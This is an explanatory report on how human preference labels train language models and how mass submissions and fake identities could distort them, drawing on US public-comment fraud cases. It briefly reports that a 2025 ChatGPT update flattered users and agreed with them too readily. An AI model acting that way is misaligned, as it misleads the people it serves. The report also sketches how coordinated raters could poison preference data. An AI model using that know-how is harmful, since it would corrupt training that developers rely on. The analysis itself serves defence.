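# Protecting human feedback for AI training against mass submissions and fake identities

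## How human feedback trains AI models, and how numbers can be faked

Developers of AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, train them partly on human judgements of their answers. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses those comparisons to train a second model to score answers. The developer then trains the main model to produce answers that score highly. Anyone who can submit many judgements, or pose as many people, can distort what the model learns. US government agencies have faced a similar problem for two decades in the public comments they collect before adopting a rule.

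### From a rater's screen to a trained model

RLHF starts from the preference label, one rater's record of which of two model answers is better. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) say the method is appealing because people are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at writing rules for it.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chipmaker NVIDIA collected one large, published set of such labels. A rater sees a prompt, drawn from real users' conversations with chatbots, and answers from two different models. The rater scores the pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), or marks both answers as invalid, and adds a justification of 10 to 50 words. Three to five people judge each pair independently. The team keeps the three scores that agree most closely,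 averages them and rounds the result. For example, if the scores are 2, 2, 1, −1 and −3, the team keeps 2, 2 and 1, and the pair enters the dataset with a score of 2, meaning that the second answer is better. The team drops the pair if the three closest scores span more than two points or if even one rater marked both answers as invalid.

Those filters work well against careless raters, but coordinated raters could defeat them. If three of the five raters were acting together, their scores would probably be the three that agree most, and the procedure would then discard the two honest scores. A single rater can also remove any pair from the dataset by marking "neither".

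Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers commonly reduce graded ratings to a binary signal before training on them. This discards much of the rater's original answer. The label records only which answer the rater liked better, even when both are wrong.

The labels next go into a reward model, a model trained on preference labels to score answers. The usual way to fit it is the Bradley–Terry formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Write r_A and r_B for the scores of answers A and B. Then

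P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

When the scores are equal, A's predicted probability of winning is one half, and it rises towards 1 as A's lead grows. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it. The textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes training as adjusting the scores until the predicted win probabilities match the win rates in the human data.

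If 100 raters compare A with B and 60 prefer A, the best fit sets P at 0.6. Solving the formula for the gap gives r_A − r_B = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5) ≈ 0.41. If ten of those 60 raters had chosen B, the gap would be zero.

In real training, however, few pairs get a hundred labels. The reward model has to generalise from a sparse set of comparisons to prompts and answers that no rater saw, and to users who never rated anything. Each label, including a false one, therefore affects how the model scores answers beyond the pair that was rated.

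In the last step, the main model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the main model from drifting too far from its starting point. According to Halpern and colleagues, in the ideal case where this training reaches its optimum, the odds of A over B grow by a factor of exp(β × gap) relative to the starting model, where β measures how hard the developer pushes towards high reward. If the starting model was equally likely to give either answer, then with the gap of 0.41 and β = 1, the trained model chooses A over B 60% of the time, just like the raters. With β = 5 it chooses A 88% of the time, and with β = 10, 98%. Training can therefore turn a modest majority among raters into near-uniformity in the model's answers, and it can also amplify small errors in the reward model.

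*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a small-scale run of the whole process. The researchers gathered 18,891 comparisons from 1,819 people, about ten each, of explanations meant to help people reach decisions about texts. They fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to the comparisons and used it to train a language model, scoring eight candidate explanations per text. In 550 new trials, people preferred the trained model's explanations to unoptimised ones 62.2% of the time. But the trained model also tended to cite signs of human authorship in texts that an AI had written, so raters' preference for its explanations did not show that they were correct.

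Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the main model directly on the preference labels, without a separate reward model, so that the preferred answer in each pair becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. It keeps the Bradley–Terry formula, but the reward gap now measures how far training has shifted the odds between the two answers from those in the starting model. Whoever controls the labels can still influence what the model learns, just as they could with a separate reward model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that DPO contains no theory of whose preferences count, and that pooling comparisons from many people does not yield a neutral "human preference" under either method.

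The formula has no term for the rater, which is the weakness that matters most here. Standard training treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth, so a hundred labels from one person count as much as one label each from a hundred people.

### Four places where judgements enter

Paid raters supply most of the labels behind the best-known models, and developers usually hire them through data vendors. Two vendors, Scale AI and Translated, recruited and managed the more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions who worked on NVIDIA's dataset. According to Lambert, a small contract costs around $500,000 and delivers labels in weekly batches over about six weeks. Developers therefore learn about individual raters second-hand. Outsiders know even less. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model had been released with its full human preference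 data and the methods used to collect it.

Ordinary users also give feedback, by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down or by choosing between two answers shown side by side. Some products use these clicks in training, while others use them only to compare models. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has done both. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes an April 2025 update that used thumbs data from ChatGPT as an additional reward signal. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it. The update combined several changes, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI also wrote that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This was not an attack, but it shows that clicks from the general public can reach the training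 of a very widely used model, and that their weight relative to other signals matters.

Public leaderboards also collect human feedback. On Arena, the most prominent, anyone can chat with AI models, compare their answers and vote. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that every major lab uses it and that its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. Arena's votes rank finished models, so they affect training less directly. But if a developer chose between two candidate versions of a model by their Arena scores, voters would influence the model even if no vote entered a training set.

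The top models on Arena have nearly equal scores. In the first week of September 2026, the leading model had 1,507 points from 27,189 votes and the runner-up had 1,505 from 72,099, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Arena uses the Elo scale from chess, which is the Bradley–Terry formula in other units. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so a two-point lead means an expected win rate of 50.3%. All of the top ten scored at least 1,492, so the first would beat the tenth in at most about 52% of votes. IT之家 rightly treats gaps within the margin of error as ties, but headlines about first place tend not to, which makes it worthwhile for someone to raise a model's score by even a few points.

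Public consultations ask people how models should behave in general, rather than which of two answers they prefer. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed parts of it where they did not. Such a consultation changes the written rules that developers train models to follow, so successfully distorting it could affect many answers at once.

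### Notice and comment

US agencies have long experience with more formal open consultations. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency must, with some exceptions, publish a notice of a proposed rule and let the public respond with "data, views, or arguments" before making the rule. Anyone may comment, including trade associations and private individuals. The agency collects the comments in a docket, a public online file for that rule, and its staff must consider the relevant material in them. It then publishes the final rule with a concise statement of the rule's basis and purpose. If someone challenges the rule, courts require the agency to show that it considered and answered every comment that raised a significant issue. This outline follows *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021) by the Administrative Conference of the United States, the federal body that studies how agencies work.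 Most dockets receive few comments, but a few receive enormous numbers. The Center for Progressive Reform puts the 2017 docket on net neutrality at over 20 million comments.

Unlike a preference label, a comment can contain a reason, which an official can assess regardless of who sent it. NVIDIA's raters also wrote down their reasons, but the Bradley–Terry formula uses only which response they preferred.

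### Four things that look alike in a tally

If the 100 raters who split 60 to 40 for answer A are joined by 40 more labels, all for B, the tally becomes 60 to 80. The fitted reward gap moves from 0.41 to ln(60/80) = −0.29, and training will favour B. At least four different things could explain the added labels.

Forty more people may have looked at the two answers and honestly preferred B. In that case, nobody did anything wrong. The new total may be closer to the truth if the original 100 people were unrepresentative, but it may also be further away, because volunteers are the people who heard about the question and cared enough to act. A count of volunteers therefore measures turnout as well as opinion.

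Or an organiser may have asked supporters to choose B, and 40 of them did. In rulemaking this is called a mass comment campaign, an organised submission of many identical or nearly identical comments, usually by real people. Campaigners supply a template letter and their members sign it. Each signature is useful evidence that one person was willing to sign, but the 40 letters contain only one argument. The number of letters also depends on the organiser's reach, so a group with a large mailing list will outnumber one without, even if the public is evenly divided.

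In a sybil attack, by contrast, one party acts through many identities that the system treats as separate people. If one person votes through 40 accounts, the count includes 39 people who do not exist.

The last possibility is that someone submitted the 40 judgements under the names of real people who knew nothing about it. In rulemaking, a comment filed this way is called a falsely attributed comment. This can do more damage than invented identities because the names would pass a check against public records, and some of the people named may hold the opposite view.

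Only the sybil attack and the use of stolen names are fraud, because only they involve lying about who is speaking. People who agree with each other, or who sign a letter someone else drafted, are telling the truth about who they are. The Administrative Conference of the United States makes much the same distinction. It says that widespread participation, including mass comments, is not in itself a problem, but that false attribution can harm the people whose names are taken, deceive the agency and expose the culprit to criminal prosecution. Advocacy groups had pressed for a similar distinction while the recommendation was still in draft. In Free Press' *Pro democracy groups and leaders urge federal agencies not to silence public*, they objected to grouping comments from the public at large with fraudulent ones, and worried that the draft still made mass comments sound like a disruption.

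The reward model receives 60 labels for A and 80 for B in all four cases, so it fits the same gap whether or not the labels are honest. A volume attack tries to sway a result by the number of submissions, whoever makes them, and can therefore succeed without fake accounts. Perfect identity checks would stop the sybil attack but not the mailing list.

Some cases fall between these types. A company might secretly pay 40 real people to vote as instructed. To the developer, such a group behaves much like a set of fake accounts. Both are blocs, meaning sets of accounts that submit judgements under one party's direction. Machine-written text is also hard to classify. The Administrative Conference defines computer-generated comments as those whose content comes from software rather than a human, which doesn't establish whether a real person stands behind them. Someone who has a chatbot draft a letter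 and then signs it deceives nobody about who is speaking, but the same chatbot can write 40 different letters for 40 people who do not exist.

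## What happened when public comment dockets were flooded

### Net neutrality, 2017

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadband, adopted net neutrality rules in 2015. The rules barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites and from charging companies for faster delivery. In 2017, under a new chairman, the FCC proposed repealing them and received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General's office investigated for about four years and found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported in *New York Attorney General*.

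Three sources account for almost all of the fakes. Broadband for America, an industry group whose members include AT&T, paid for a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal. A 19-year-old in California filed more than 7.7 million against it. The investigators could not trace another 1.6 million, which also supported net neutrality and often had mailing addresses outside the United States.

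The 7.7 million comments were a simple sybil attack. The 19-year-old who submitted them, a college student, used automated software and fake names, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). Two years earlier, BuzzFeed News' *The New Way To Hack Democracy* had described what were probably the same comments, nearly eight million identical sentences submitted with email addresses from a website called FakeMailGenerator. Many gave home addresses on streets that do not exist in the listed city.

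The industry campaign was harder to spot because it used real people's names. Broadband for America spent $4.2 million, or about 50 cents per comment, and the work passed through several layers of contractors. The last layer was lead generators, companies that collect and sell consumers' contact details. They were supposed to use advertisements and prizes such as gift cards to persuade people to sign a comment, but nearly all of them made up the responses, according to the Attorney General's findings reported by Insurance Journal (2023).

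One of these contractors, a small California advertising company called LCX Digital, claimed that its advertisements had persuaded more than 1.5 million people, but none of them had agreed to anything. According to the investigators' account, quoted in BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”*, the company had copied about 1.4 million names and addresses from a stolen database posted online in 2016. It took most of the rest from its own work on an earlier FCC docket. The Attorney General's office found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, although it said the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs. AI developers who hire raters through vendors are similarly removed from the people whose judgements they buy.

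Reporters at BuzzFeed News uncovered the LCX scheme mainly through records of who had uploaded the comments. The FCC refused to give them its server logs but released details of the comments that campaigns had uploaded in bulk. The reporters checked large samples of the email addresses against a website that lists addresses exposed in data breaches. Media Bridge, a political consultancy that had hired LCX, had uploaded one group of 1.9 million comments in which 94% of the addresses came from the same breach. For every other major uploader, the overlap with that breach was 50% or less.

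Media Bridge replied that a high match rate is a sign of validity, since most Americans appear in some breached database. That would explain why its list overlapped heavily with breaches in general, but not why it overlapped so heavily with one breach when no other uploader's list did. The reporters also checked 100 randomly chosen comments and found the same names and street addresses as in the stolen file, including an address with underscores in place of spaces. About 100,000 names and addresses from a 2016 docket on cable boxes appeared again in 2017, 99.9% of them unchanged. A real campaign could hardly have persuaded nearly all of the same people to comment on a different subject a year later.

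The data scientist Jeff Kao analysed the text of the comments and found that 1.3 million were variations on one template, with software swapping words to make each look original. He also estimated that 99.7% of the comments that were neither duplicates nor prewritten favoured keeping the rules, though this figure leaves out everyone who honestly signed a form letter.

The fake comments probably didn't change the outcome. The FCC voted 3–2 for repeal, along party lines. By the Attorney General's figures, about 9.3 million fake comments supported net neutrality and 8.5 million opposed it, so more of them favoured the side that lost. In the earlier fight, in 2014, a conservative group helped by Media Bridge's founder gathered nearly 800,000 comments against net neutrality and declared a "landslide", but the FCC then adopted the rules 3–2 with its Democrats in favour. The industry may not have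 expected to change any votes in 2017. Arbel quotes internal industry documents from the Attorney General's report that describe the aim as giving the chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal.

Three lead generators agreed in 2021 to pay more than $4.4 million in penalties and repaid profits. LCX and two other companies agreed to pay $615,000 in 2023. The settlements also covered work on campaigns beyond the FCC. Insurance Journal reported more than a million fake comments in other rulemakings. About 900,000 of those, filed in dockets of the Environmental Protection Agency and the federal bureau that manages offshore energy, used responses that LCX had fabricated.

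### Emails to California's air regulators

In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 to reject two rules meant to shift homes from gas heaters to electric heat pumps. The agency had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules before the vote, while a typical agenda item draws fewer than ten comments.

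The emails came through CiviClick, which sells advocacy campaign software that it advertises as AI-powered. The company was hired by Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant and partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas. Klink did not answer reporters' questions about who paid for the campaign. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region from its own database. If so, 20,000 emails would mean a response rate of at most 4%, which is believable for a genuine campaign, but a company promoting its product would also be likely to claim that it had contacted that many people.

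Agency staff had reasons to be suspicious. One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that the officer's own staff had written. Takemura reported in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that several messages appeared to be from different people but came from a single CiviClick address. This proves little by itself, since a platform that sends letters for its users might well send them all from one account.

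The agency then contacted 172 of the people named on the emails. Five replied. Two confirmed they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about it.

Three denials in five replies is 60%, but five replies are far too few to estimate the share of the 20,000 emails that were unauthorised. Even if the five were a random sample of the emails, the 95% confidence interval for that share would run from about 15% to 95%.

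The five people who replied, 3% of those contacted, were also self-selected. People who discover a forged letter in their name may be more likely to reply than people who signed one willingly, and some of those who denied it may have forgotten clicking through a form months earlier. Both would make forgery look more common than it was. But forged emails with false contact details would produce no replies, which would make it look less common. Without some assumption about the 167 people who didn't reply, the agency could conclude only that between 3 and 170 of the 172 had not authorised their emails. If all 172 had replied and 60% had denied writing, the interval would have been 53% to 67%.

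The agency said that it could not draw a definitive conclusion about the batch. Some of the coverage was less careful. Government Technology republished the Los Angeles Times story that broke the case as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, though the article itself says it is unclear how the campaign used AI. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* also blamed AI for swaying the vote, but reported further down that the agency had not definitively concluded that AI wrote the comments. CiviClick's chief executive has denied using AI to write these emails, but confirmed that the company sells tools for personalising messages. The denial comes from an interested party, so the question remains open. In March 2026, California lawmakers asked the state's attorney general to investigate (CleanTechnica, 2026).

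The emails may have influenced the vote. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that they almost certainly did, and Klink claimed in a sponsored article that they had made "a massive difference". But the board was under other pressure too. The local US Attorney had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules, and about 250 people joined the board meeting to speak for or against them. The result would have been reversed if two members had voted the other way, but nobody has shown that the emails changed that many votes.

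A smaller case in the San Francisco Bay Area produced firmer evidence of false attribution. A coalition organised by the Bay Area Council, a business group, used a platform called Speak4 to email board members of the regional air district, which was considering its own rules on gas appliances. A watchdog group obtained 85 of the emails through a public records request. The San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least 10 were sent without the consent of the people named on them, according to the Sierra Club (2026), an environmental group that supports such rules. The true number may be higher, because the newspaper could count only people who denied sending an email. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, treated all 85 as letters not written by concerned residents, which goes beyond what the Chronicle confirmed.

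Green reported that the oil company Chevron gave the Bay Area Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. This is poor evidence that Chevron funded the emails, which Takemura dates to 2025 and the Chronicle had exposed by March 2026. The district's staff recommended delaying the water heater rule by a year, but the emails were only part of the local opposition, and nobody has isolated their effect.

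### Sign-ins on Washington's income tax

A case from Washington State is closer to AI preference data because the submissions contained no arguments. The state legislature lets anyone register online as "pro" or "con" on a bill before a hearing. In February 2026, tens of thousands of names were registered against a 9.9% tax on income above $1 million, though they may not all have belonged to real people.

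Some of the names were certainly false. They included the leaders of unions that supported the bill and a state senator co-sponsoring it, whom someone had twice signed in as "con". Invest in Washington Now, a group campaigning for the tax, said it had confirmed more than 100 fraudulent sign-ins, GeekWire reported. April Berg, the chair of the House Finance Committee, said an initial investigation had found "potentially tens of thousands of instances of fraudulent or duplicate data" (Washington State House Democrats, *Finance Chair April Berg on Public Comment Manipulation on the Millionaire’s Tax*, 2026). That figure includes duplicates, which can be fraudulent but can also occur when someone clicks twice or two people share a name.

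Unmitigated Risk's *The Data Doesn’t Support the Narrative* (2026), a blog post critical of the press coverage, analysed 123,289 sign-in records and found oddities on both sides. About 2,800 "con" names appeared only overnight. On the "pro" side, 934 sign-ins arrived in five hours early one morning, with no name repeated, and 807 of those names never appeared in the daytime records. Removing the overnight-only names still left 90,408 opponents and 9,112 supporters, roughly ten to one.

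The post goes too far in treating the overnight "pro" batch as a curated list. People need to sign in only once, so an honest supporter who did it at 3 a.m. would also be missing from the daytime records. The lack of repeated names is weak evidence too. The post predicted about 60 repeats, but it estimated the variety of names from daytime records in which some people had signed in more than once, which makes names look less varied than they are. If the 934 people came from a population with 300,000 equally common full names, the post's formula predicts only about 1.5 repeats, and the chance of seeing none would be better than one in five.

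The ten-to-one margin is more solid, but it shows only that the overnight oddities did not create the lead. It cannot rule out fakes entered during the day, because the public records contain no internet addresses and the system did not verify identities. The form required a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated programs, but a person can solve one and then type in any name.

Wilson (2026) covered the episode under the headline *Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments*. Automated tools may have filled in the forms, and Invest in Washington Now pointed to sign-ins that arrived within seconds of each other. But these sign-ins consist only of a name and a position, so they included no comment text that a language model could have generated.

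The legislature passed the tax anyway. In November 2026 the state's voters rejected a repeal, as Law360 reported in *Wash. Voters Reject Repeal Of Tax On Millionaires*. Opinion may have shifted by then, and voters are a different group from people who follow committee hearings. Still, even if nearly all of the 90,000 opponents were genuine, their ten-to-one lead was a poor guide to what the electorate wanted.

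### The comment counter on Regulations.gov

Until September 2026, a commenter could inflate the comment count on a federal docket without inventing anyone. Most federal agencies collect comments through Regulations.gov, a website run by the General Services Administration. When a commenter attached a file, the form included a question about whether the file contained comments from more than one person or organisation and, if so, how many. This was useful because one file can hold a petition with thousands of signatures, but the form accepted any number up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the docket's public total.

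In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe testing this loophole on a Bureau of Land Management docket. The total rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. GSA removed the question on September 4, 2026, a date they established by comparing archived copies of the website's code. Six days later, GSA changed the label on the count to make clear that it includes unpublished comments. It did not correct the old totals, so the test docket still showed 1,037,743 comments received and 4,477 posted.

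The loophole may already have misled the press. News reports cited 500,000 comments on a White House budget office proposal to change federal grant rules. The docket showed 496,606 comments received but only 164,654 posted. Marcum and Haddad call the lower figure the true count. It is better read as a minimum, since agencies leave some genuine comments unposted. Still, ordinary delays and exclusions are unlikely to account for all of the other 332,000.

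To see whether others had used the loophole, Marcum and Haddad took a random sample of 300 proposed rules whose comment periods had closed since January 2025. For most of them, the number of comments received was close to the number posted, but for a few the numbers were far apart. A maintenance order for a single Airbus model, which would usually attract a handful of comments, showed 656,575 received and 4 posted. A Copyright Office rule about paying royalties online showed 91,510 received and none posted. Marcum and Haddad could not prove that anyone had inflated these totals, but they could think of no other explanation.

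Some large gaps between comments received and comments posted have harmless causes. The EPA, for example, often posts one letter to represent thousands of identical ones. Its docket on which waters federal law protects listed 121,798 comments received and 2,095 posted. Of those posted, 47 were representative letters from mass comment campaigns. That comment period also ended after the agency had removed the question from the form, so the loophole is unlikely to explain the gap.

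### How large dockets usually get

Most of these cases drew attention because their comment counts looked enormous. Whether a count is suspicious depends on how often honest dockets reach it. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) provides some of this background, using 62,432 rulemaking dockets on Regulations.gov with 19.77 million published comments. The average is about 317 comments per docket, but hardly any docket is close to that average because a small number of very large ones hold much of the total.

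The distribution of comments per docket is heavy-tailed, so extreme values are far more common than they would be under a bell curve. It roughly follows a power law, in which the share of dockets with more than x comments falls in proportion to x^(−α), for a constant α. If α were 1 and 1,000 dockets had more than 100 comments each, about 100 would have more than 1,000, and about 10 would have more than 10,000. Such a distribution has no cutoff that separates normal dockets from abnormal ones. A strict power law does not fit the data from recent years. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of docket size follows a bell curve, fits the tail about as well as a power law and also allows for very large dockets.

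The largest dockets are also drawing more comments. Published comments rose from an average of about 46,000 a year from 2000 to 2007 to 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025, and the increase did not come from agencies opening more dockets. Marcum and Paine attribute it to a few dockets that attract large, mobilised responses. A recent Census Bureau proposal about whom to count as a resident, for example, drew an organised campaign and more than 100,000 comments.

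A large count is therefore weak evidence of fraud by itself. It doesn't show that the comments are genuine either, because Marcum and Paine counted every published comment, and the largest counts may include some of the fakes that LCX and similar companies sent to federal agencies. Their data also leave out the FCC, which runs its own comment system, and regional bodies such as the South Coast district. But if comments to regional agencies follow a similar pattern, a batch of 20,000 should be compared with the counts for other proposals that affected millions of households and had a paid campaign against them, rather than with a typical agenda item there, which draws fewer than ten comments.

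## Why agencies weigh arguments rather than count comments

A federal agency flooded with comments can reach a lawful decision without knowing how many of them are genuine. It must answer the relevant points that commenters raise, but it does not have to side with the majority. This rule is the main legal defence against mass submissions, and it requires no identity checks. However, it also lets an agency set aside the majority view when the comments are genuine.

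### What the law requires

The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to consider the "relevant matter presented" in comments (5 U.S.C. 553(c)). Marcum and Paine, who both handled public comments as federal officials, point out that the Act does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. The Supreme Court restated in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that agencies must answer significant comments.

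A comment's significance depends on its content. *Rulemaking, Democracy, and Torrents of E-Mail* (Mendelson, 2011) quotes a test from *Home Box Office v. FCC*, a 1977 decision of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agency rules. Under this test, a significant comment makes a point that would be relevant to the decision if true and would require a change to the proposed rule if accepted. The commenter must also give some basis for believing the point, so an agency can ignore pure speculation.

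Suppose an agency misplaces a decimal point and overstates a rule's benefits tenfold. A thousand letters that say only "I oppose this rule" would not pass the test, but one that points out the error would, and a court could set the rule aside if the agency ignored it. If 10,000 people then sent copies of that letter, the agency would still have only one mistake to correct.

In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (1987), the D.C. Circuit wrote that rulemaking is not a process in which "the majority of commenters prevail by sheer weight of numbers". In *U.S. Cellular v. FCC* (2001), it held that the FCC did not have to take the approach most commenters favoured.

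Sometimes a statute makes public preference irrelevant. The Endangered Species Act requires the government to use only the best scientific and commercial data when deciding whether a species is threatened. When the Fish and Wildlife Service considered listing the polar bear, it received about 670,000 comments. Comments that said only whether the writer wanted the bear protected could not lawfully affect the decision.

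Agencies tell the public much the same thing. The EPA, defending an earlier proposal on which waters federal law protects, wrote that "the comment process is not a vote" and that one well-supported comment is often more informative than a thousand form letters. The Daily Signal's hostile opinion piece *EPA’s Shocking Actions to Gain Support for Its Water Rule* quotes this and objects that the agency was using social media to gather support for the same rule. The objection has some force, because an agency that gives numbers no weight has little reason to collect them except to impress outsiders.

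### The net neutrality repeal in court

When critics asked the FCC to delay its repeal of net neutrality rules because of the fake comments submitted in 2017, the agency replied in its order that it had not relied on comments without substance, or on the many near-identical ones that merely took a side. By that reasoning, it did not need to separate the fake comments from the genuine ones.

In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit upheld most of the repeal but struck down a part that stopped states from adopting their own net neutrality rules. It also found that the FCC had not adequately addressed public safety, access to utility poles, and a subsidy for low-income households' phone and internet service, and it sent those three issues back to the agency. None of these rulings depended on the fake comments. On public safety, Santa Clara County in California and a few other commenters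 had warned that emergency services could suffer if internet providers were free to slow traffic. The court ruled that the agency had failed to consider their argument, a ruling that no number of form letters could have won. But the agency only had to answer the argument, and in 2020 the FCC addressed the three issues and kept the repeal.

Comment counts can still enter a court case through the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorize agency decisions of vast economic and political significance. The first Trump administration argued that the Clean Power Plan, a rule on emissions from power plants, was politically significant in this sense partly because it had drawn 4.3 million comments. In The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Comments and the Major Questions Doctrine*, Natasha Brunstein and Richard Revesz object that opponents could then weaken a rule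 in court by flooding the docket with millions of comments, even ones that praise the rule, because only the total would matter. They also note that the same administration defended the net neutrality repeal, which had drawn several times as many comments.

### How agencies treat campaigns in practice

Agencies seem to give mass campaigns little weight. In *Lost in the flood?*, Balla, Beck and colleagues (2022) studied 1,049 campaigns in 22 EPA rulemakings between 2012 and 2017. The EPA cited campaigns in its published responses, but at lower rates than other comments. An earlier working paper with the same title (2019) concluded that campaigns drew a limited procedural response but not a substantive one, meaning that the agency acknowledged some of them without changing its rules to suit them.

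Some of the campaigns' poor record may reflect what they asked for, so it does not prove that the EPA held their numbers against them. Campaigns often ask an agency to abandon a rule or make it much stricter, and agencies find it hard to make such large changes after publishing a proposal. Courts require the final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposed one; otherwise, the agency has to publish a new notice and take comments again. *When Will They Listen?*, a study of rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. Requests for clearer wording succeeded more than half the time, while requests for substantive changes succeeded significantly less often.

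### The case for paying attention to numbers

The legal scholar Nina Mendelson, whose article sets out much of this case law, agrees that agencies should not treat comments as votes, but argues that they give the number of comments too little weight. Many rules depend on questions that no study can settle, such as how much more people should pay for electricity to get cleaner air, or whether a convenient infant bath seat is worth the added risk of drowning. Congress often leaves such questions to agencies. As Elena Kagan wrote before joining the Supreme Court, agency officials have "neither democratic warrant nor special competence" to make these value judgements.

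A million comments pointing out the same arithmetic error are no more useful than one. But when a million people say they would rather pay more and breathe cleaner air, each of them adds some information about what the public wants, and an expert who ignores how many said so has no better evidence to use instead.

Mendelson gives several examples of agencies doing this. The FCC's 2003 proposal to let companies own more broadcast stations in one market drew over a million comments, 99.9% of them opposed, and the agency held to its position. In 2002, the National Park Service proposed to allow jet skis in two areas of Assateague Island National Seashore. Of about 7,600 comments, 7,264 were for a complete ban there and another 43 were for one in every national park, together 96%. About 170 were for the proposal. In the final rule, the agency discussed safety and crowding but did not respond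 to the general demand for a ban. The Park Service also expanded snowmobile access in Yellowstone after receiving 360,000 comments, reportedly 80% of them for a ban.

Mendelson's explanation is partly about the courts. A judge may overturn a rule because the agency left a technical objection unanswered, but she had found no decision overturning one because the agency ignored the values commenters expressed. Officials with limited time therefore have good reason to concentrate on technical comments, which come mostly from organised groups that can afford lawyers and experts. In a study she cites of 40 rulemakings with no more than 200 comments each, businesses submitted over 57% of the comments and public interest groups 6%. Another study she cites, of three rules that drew many comments, found that laypeople's comments nearly always raised concerns relevant to the agency's legal task, even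 when they lacked technical detail.

A rule that rewards only sophisticated arguments thus favours people who can pay for them, and mass campaigns may help to correct this. *Public Pressure* used the kind of text analysis that detects plagiarism to match millions of comments to the groups behind them. It found that well-funded interests tend to dominate other forms of lobbying, but not mass campaigns. Mass campaigns can still serve those interests, as the broadband industry's did in 2017.

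Agencies have sometimes given values more weight. The Agriculture Department stopped producers from labelling irradiated food as "organic" and said it based this solely on consumer preference, as shown by overwhelming public comment. In 1997, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration considered letting people have airbag off switches fitted. Of 700 comments, 600 came from the general public, and these almost universally favoured letting anyone have one. The agency thought people wanted the switches because they were misjudging the risk, and its focus groups suggested that better information would reduce the misconceptions. It then sharply restricted the switches and added a public education campaign.

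Mendelson proposes that an agency investigate further when it receives many comments that lean heavily one way, make a coherent and legally relevant point, and conflict with the agency's plan. It could commission a poll, hold focus groups, convene a randomly chosen citizen jury or refer the question to more senior officials. If agencies are unwilling to do this, she says, they should tell the public plainly that they give no weight to preferences alone.

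### Self-selection and fake names

The usual reply is that commenters select themselves. The law professor Stuart Benjamin has suggested polling random samples instead. Mendelson answers that polls reach far fewer people and that many of those contacted do not respond. Her objection about numbers is weak. A random sample of 1,000 people measures opinion to within about three percentage points, and a million volunteers may be further off, because adding volunteers does not correct for who volunteers. Her point about non-response is better. Pollsters also have to ask people about a rule that most of them have never heard of, whereas commenters have reacted to an actual proposal.

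How much a lopsided count reveals depends on how much likelier one side is to comment. Let p be the share of people with an opinion who oppose a rule, and suppose that each opponent is k times as likely to comment as each supporter. Then

opposing comments / supporting comments = k × p / (1 − p)

In the FCC's 2003 docket, opposing comments outnumbered supporting ones by about 999 to 1. If the public had been evenly divided, opponents would have had to be 999 times as likely to comment as supporters. Even if they were 100 times as likely, about 91% of people with an opinion opposed the rule. The count was therefore probably evidence of real opposition, despite heavy self-selection. A ten-to-one count is much weaker evidence. Opponents of Washington's income tax outnumbered supporters ten to one in the sign-ins, yet voters later kept the tax. If the sign-ins were genuine and opinion had not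 shifted, opponents were at least ten times as likely to sign in as supporters.

This reasoning fails once fake comments are possible. One group of real people can be only so much more motivated than another, but one student with a script filed 7.7 million comments. Mendelson defends form letters on the grounds that people put their own names to them, and so will send one only if it roughly matches their views. That was reasonable in 2011, but in 2017 contractors signed millions of people's names without asking them. She did foresee paid campaigns that pose as popular movements, and suggested that commenters affirm that nobody is paying them, but a contractor willing to invent a person's consent would presumably make that affirmation falsely too.

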